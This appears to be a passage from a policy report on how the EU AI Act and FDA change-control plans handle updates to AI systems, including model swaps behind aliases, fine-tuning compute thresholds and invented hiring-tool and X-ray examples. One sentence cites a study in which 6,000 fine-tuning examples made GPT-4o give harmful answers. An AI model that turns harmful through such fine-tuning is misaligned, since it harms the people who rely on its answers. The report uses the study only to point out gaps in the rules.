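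Trial rollouts, such as OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update, are hard to classify under the Act. If a hiring vendor sends 5 per cent of live applications to a new version, it may be running a test or it may already have deployed a modified system, and CERRE considers both readings possible. The Act generally exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It allows real-world tests of high-risk systems on conditions that include a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

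### Which records would show a change

Several of the Act's duties depend on knowing which configuration was running. The most durable record is the technical documentation, which a provider must keep for ten years after putting the system on the market. It must cover the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, any changes planned in advance, and relevant changes over the system's life. It also covers training methods and data, so it should include a vendor's own fine-tune. The Act doesn't mention system prompts, so a prompt edit will appear only if the vendor treats the prompt as part of the system's design. A vendor also can't record a new checkpoint from the model company without knowing about it.

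Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act lists specific items that logs must contain for remote biometric identification, but not for hiring tools. A log that can't distinguish two checkpoints or two prompts would serve Article 12's purpose badly, yet no explicit rule requires the vendor to record either. Technical standards may eventually fill this gap, but by October 2026 only one of the planned standards had been published, and it concerns quality management (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

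Post-market monitoring requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, and under the European Union's amendments the Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027. Monitoring can detect a prompt edit, a new checkpoint or a fine-tune without anyone reporting it, but only if the change affects something the plan tracks. For example, a plan that tracks the overall shortlisting rate won't reveal a shift between groups.

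Providers also have to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and sooner for deaths or widespread harm. A breach of anti-discrimination law can count as a serious incident. While investigating, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This rule would matter in a case like GPT-4o's, where OpenAI changed the prompt and then the weights within two days. However, it takes effect only after somebody has noticed the harm, and these rules don't require providers to report a configuration change that causes no serious incident.

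Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They know about their own prompt edits, but can usually detect the vendor's changes only through the results. Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that score people's credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they must update that assessment if relevant elements change. A lender would therefore have a reason to ask the model company about a new checkpoint, though the rule doesn't oblige the company to answer.

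### When fine-tuning makes someone a model's provider

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't specify how much modification creates a new model. The Commission addressed this in guidelines in July 2025. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

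The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. In the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) offers ways to estimate the total from the hardware or from the model's architecture. A common estimate from the architecture is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Running the model on one token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

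Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and the hiring vendor then fine-tunes it on 6,000 past shortlisting decisions of 500 tokens each.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Vendor's fine-tune | 3 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tune is about 1.7 million times too small to reach the threshold, although Jan Betley's team needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The calculation also does not account for what the examples contain. If the recruiters behind the 6,000 decisions had marked people down for career breaks, the model would probably learn to do the same, but the fine-tune would use the same compute as one on fair decisions of the same length.

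A vendor that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fallback. Freshfields, another law firm, gives this as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. If the model above falls in the group without systemic risk, the fallback is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 63 times lower than the true threshold. A vendor could become a provider after far less training because it lacked information. The 6,000-example fine-tune would still be about 26,000 times too small to reach the fallback.

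None of this applies to the company that made the original model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines, that company's later training is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The GPT-4o checkpoint of April 2025 would therefore have been legally the same model, however much compute OpenAI had used.

### The case for and against a compute threshold

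A company can calculate compute before it starts training, without testing the model's behaviour or agreeing on which test questions matter. It also can't hide a large training run by choosing a favourable checkpoint, as it might if the threshold were based on test scores. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said a related threshold, used to help decide which models count as general-purpose, was fairly straightforward for companies to apply. A high threshold also spares small firms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become its provider only in exceptional circumstances.

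Some objections come from people who have to apply the rule. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) draw on their work with companies that build on other firms' models. They argue that the threshold can miss modifications that use little compute but substantially change a model's risks, and that compute is hard to estimate without information from the original provider. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, acknowledged such limitations.

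There is also some doubt about how firm the threshold is. Endal and colleagues stress that it is only indicative, and that a smaller modification could qualify if it changed the model's capabilities or systemic risk enough. But the Commission's FAQ describes the exceptional circumstances specifically as modifications above one-third. A company that fine-tunes on a few thousand examples will probably rely on the FAQ.

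The compute threshold is a sensible way to decide who should document what is nearly a new model, but it is a poor guide to whether behaviour has changed. This matters less in high-risk uses, because the rule on substantial modification applies to the whole system and has no minimum compute. The hiring vendor's fine-tune would not give the vendor the duties of a model provider, but it could still require a new conformity assessment of the tool. The rule on substantial modification does not apply to a chatbot outside the high-risk uses.

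### What applies in December 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting information, evaluating models, fining providers and removing a model from the market. In November Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their safety practices in response.

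The European Union amended the Act to postpone the main high-risk duties because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules on monitoring and incident reports, which are in another chapter, weren't formally postponed, but they have little practical effect because the provisions that define a high-risk system don't apply yet.

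An update can also bring an older system under the Act's high-risk rules. If a vendor puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, those rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after 2 December. Until then, the vendor can keep selling the same tool to new customers. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding working products, but also gives them a reason to avoid updates or describe them as minor. The amendments don't define a significant change in design, and it is uncertain whether a new checkpoint behind an unchanged alias would count as one.

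### A hiring tool after a model swap

Suppose a vendor launches a hiring tool in January 2028, after the rules have taken effect. The tool calls another company's language model by an alias, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to shortlist 1,000 applicants a month. On 1 June the model company points the alias at a new checkpoint.

| Applicants | Number per month | Shortlisted in May | Shortlisted in June |
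|---|---|---|---|
| With a career break | 250 | 75 (30%) | 50 (20%) |
| Without a career break | 750 | 225 (30%) | 250 (33%) |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |

The model company must have a written agreement with the vendor covering the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Since the amendments, the company can be fined for breaching this duty. But Article 25, which contains the duty, doesn't explicitly require notice of every update, so the vendor has to get that into the agreement. This may be hard, because the contracts Facchini read lacked binding notice periods. The model company may also not know that its model is sorting CVs, because providers that serve many customers through an API can see little of what those customers build.

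The vendor has to decide whether the swap was a substantial modification. It hadn't planned for the new checkpoint, and the fall from 30 to 20 per cent for people with career breaks could well affect compliance. If the swap was a substantial modification, the vendor must carry out a new conformity assessment and update its documentation, but by then the tool has already processed real applications in a form that nobody assessed. The vendor may not know about the swap. Endal and colleagues describe a company that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 and struggled to get the documentation it needed from OpenAI.

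Who made the modification is also debatable. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this rule could make the model company responsible for every hiring tool that calls its model through an alias. That result seems unlikely, and CERRE treats the relationship between changes to a model and the systems built on it as an open question.

The supermarket has to monitor the tool, but the overall shortlisting rate is 30 per cent in both months, so it would notice the problem only if it compared applicants with and without career breaks. If it noticed, it would have to tell the vendor. If it considered the tool a risk, it would also have to inform the authorities and stop using it.

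The supermarket's duties would be much heavier if it had made a substantial modification itself, for instance by adapting the tool to choose staff for promotion. It would then become the provider, perhaps without realising it, and would have to do the conformity assessment. The vendor would have to supply documentation, explain known faults and allow technical access for testing. But the Act doesn't appear to require the supermarket to tell the vendor about the change, so the vendor might never learn of these duties.

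If a staff member uses a general chatbot to compare candidates, CERRE finds it unclear whether the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. There is also no original assessment to compare the new use with. The chatbot's company can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system.

A national authority would supervise the invented hiring tool. The AI Office would generally supervise it only if one company or corporate group had developed both the model and the tool. An applicant with a career break who was rejected on 10 June could complain to a national equality body, which can obtain the vendor's documentation through the supervising authority. If the vendor never heard about the swap, that documentation will still describe the old checkpoint. The logs might show a change on 1 June, but after 10 December the vendor and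 the supermarket may both have deleted the entry for her application.

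## Approving changes in advance: medical devices in the United States

The EU exempts changes that a provider determined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of those changes must be. American medical regulation has a more developed version of the same idea. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device that uses AI, it can also approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future updates and the tests they must pass.

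### Freezing a device or resubmitting it

Regulators designed their procedures for products that stay the same, such as drugs. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes the "update problem" that learning software creates for them: after finding an algorithm safe, a regulator can authorise only the version it examined, or allow one that will change. A locked device, whose model stays fixed after authorisation, is easier to audit, but it can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients. FDA may not hear about a gradual decline, because it doesn't count as a reportable event, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI. The paper adds that more than 1,500 devices with machine learning had FDA authorisation by June 2026, and that makers generally lock them.

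The alternative is to ask FDA about each update. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes to a device on the market generally require a follow-on submission. For most AI devices this is a 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A maker that has to do this for every retraining may decide that a small improvement isn't worth the effort. FDA proposed change plans in 2019 to avoid these repeated submissions, and Congress authorised them in 2022.

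### What goes into a plan

In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 edition, which has the same title and three parts, explains each part at length.

The description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. They may include retraining to improve performance, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the model to a subgroup of the patients the device is approved for. The maker must say how often it expects to update the model, whether updates will be installed automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same ones. If the updates differ, two hospitals could be using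 different models under one product name.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The maker fixes its acceptance limits in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original prevents small losses in performance from adding up unnoticed.

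The impact assessment covers the risks and benefits of each change alone and of all the changes together. For example, retraining on images from a new scanner might make the model worse on images from an old one.

This process resembles the regression gate that deployers can put in front of a new model, except that a regulator reviews the limits and the maker can't quietly lower them. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

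### Changes that a plan can't cover

A plan can't change what a device is for, and FDA expects few plans to change which patients or conditions the device covers. In one of FDA's examples, software that analyses photographs of skin lesions has a plan for adding more smartphones. The maker can add two phones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications, but a heat-sensing camera would need a new submission. A version for patients instead of doctors would also need one, because it brings risks the plan doesn't address.

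A change on the list can also fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol. In FDA's example, a company retrains software for ventilator settings as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer in each test case). That update needs a new submission too.

The guidance is only a set of recommendations, but an authorised plan has legal force. A device that deviates from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

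### Three updates to an X-ray reader

Another of FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker plans to retrain it and make it work with more X-ray machines. FDA leaves the performance figures blank, so the numbers here are invented.

Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that the software flags, and specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes that it leaves alone. The original device had a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 85 per cent. Under the plan, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval must be at least 87 per cent for sensitivity and 82 per cent for specificity. For a measured rate p on n X-rays, that lower end is approximately

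p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The maker tests each update on 2,000 X-rays from the new machines, 600 with misplaced tubes and 1,400 with correctly placed ones. It repeats the test on images from the original machines.

| Update | Sensitivity (lower end) | Specificity (lower end) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained for two new machines | 92.0% (89.8%) | 86.0% (84.2%) | Passes |
| Retrained again on more misplaced tubes | 95.0% (93.3%) | 83.0% (81.0%) | Fails on specificity |
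| New function that detects collapsed lungs | 92.0% (89.8%) | 86.0% (84.2%) | Outside the plan |

If the first update also passes on the original machines, the maker can release it without asking FDA. The third update performs just as well, but it needs a new submission because the plan doesn't cover collapsed lungs.

The second update is harder to judge. Its measured specificity is above 82 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 81. Its overall accuracy on these X-rays would be 86.6 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent for a device that performed like the original, so it would have passed a limit on overall accuracy alone. In a hospital that takes 10,000 such X-rays a year, 200 of them with misplaced tubes, it would flag about 10 more misplaced tubes than the original and about 196 more correctly placed ones. Some radiologists would accept that trade-off. The maker can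 argue for the update in a new submission to FDA, but it can't decide after seeing the results that 81 per cent is good enough.

The source of the test images matters as much as the limits. The first update flagged 552 of 600 misplaced tubes. If 500 of the 600 images had come from the old machines, the update could have reached the same total by flagging 470 of those and only 82 of the 100 from the new machines. Its sensitivity on the new machines would then have been 82%, well below the limit.

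Repeated testing is another weak point. If an update fails testing and the maker can't resolve the failure, it has to record the failure and hold back the update. But it may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. FDA also asks makers how they will limit what they learn about a test set they reuse. An inspector should therefore look at the failed runs as well as the final one.

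*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update released in this way to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity. The maker ensured that no patient's data appeared in more than one dataset and checked that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups.

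### What users learn and what inspectors can see

FDA recommends that labelling state that a device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, because updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should also explain how users will be told about changes, for instance through a version history. FDA asks makers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell users if the results differ in a clinically important way. None of the AI companies in the earlier cases offered anything similar.

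Devices that must carry a unique identifier need a new one for each new version or model. A hospital that records the identifier with each result can later tell which version produced that result, as long as the maker treats each update as a new version.

The maker also has to create and keep the evidence that it would otherwise have sent to FDA. An inspector can ask for:

- the authorised plan, which has a title and a version number
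- the record of each change and its approval
- the test methods, results and failures
- the labelling and the monitoring data that the plan calls for

When FDA wrote the 2024 edition, the rules required makers to keep records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after release. FDA describes the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, as substantially similar.

Between inspections, however, the maker judges its own updates. If it later submits a new version, it summarises the changes it made under the plan, and FDA doesn't intend to review their adequacy again. A rival that claims equivalence must compare its device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, which stops unreviewed changes from becoming a benchmark for other products.

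### How many devices have plans

Most AI devices don't have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 (5.4 per cent). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent).

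These counts are hard to reconcile with a third. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, yet the study of 2024 counted 15 with plans in that year alone. The researchers may have defined a device or a plan differently. For nine of the 34 devices, the reviewers also had to resolve discrepancies between FDA's public database and the device's own summary. Hospitals may also struggle to find out which devices have plans.

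The public summaries vary in detail. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of the plans Dabek and colleagues studied had a public list of changes, 83 per cent a protocol and 72 per cent an impact assessment. About three-quarters described how the maker would notify users. Of those, 70 per cent relied on labelling or instructions, 33 per cent on messages in the software and 30 per cent on direct correspondence. A doctor who has used a device for a year may not reread the instructions, so he or she seems more likely to notice a message on the screen.

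The radiology review scored each device's public documentation from zero to eight. Scores covered the whole range and averaged five. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, since makers can leave trade secrets out of public documents. But an outside auditor who suspects that a device has become less accurate can't tell from the summary whether the maker should already have acted.

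Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Some makers may not need a plan because they don't intend to update their devices. The three studies count and describe plans, but they don't establish how often makers use them or whether patients benefit, which FDA would need to know to judge the policy.

### Devices built on another company's model

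The guidance applies to devices that the maker intends to modify. Suppose a company sells software that reads patients' messages and advises whether they need urgent care, and the software calls another company's language model by an alias. When the model's provider points the alias at a new checkpoint, the device changes before its maker can test it. The maker has then failed to follow its plan, even though it took no action. A significant change would probably have needed a new submission first.

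A snapshot would only partly help, because the model company could still change its filters. A stricter filter could block a message about an overdose that the device handled correctly in testing. When the snapshot expired, the device maker would have to move to a model that didn't exist when FDA approved the plan. A plan is not permission for "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. Advance approval works much better if the maker runs an open model on its own computers.

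It is unclear how many medical devices use generative AI in a regulated way. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that none on the market did. But IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, says the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device in which patients interact with a language model, in December 2025. Both could be right if UpDoc was not yet on sale.

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the paper contains 26 questions and is not guidance. The paper lists limited visibility into other companies' models as a risk, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that device makers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

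One idea in the paper is a master file, in which a model company would give FDA information about its model to help it review devices built on the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove safety and effectiveness. The file could give FDA information that a device maker can't obtain. But unless the model company updated the file and warned device makers before each change, the file would soon describe an old configuration, much like a system card that doesn't name a snapshot.

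The paper also suggests that makers could run a modified device through its benchmarks again. If the device gives free-text advice, another language model may have to grade the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for these judge models. The article proposes that when a judge model has selected an update, the maker should also document an independent clinical evaluation.

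The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, which gave competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance.
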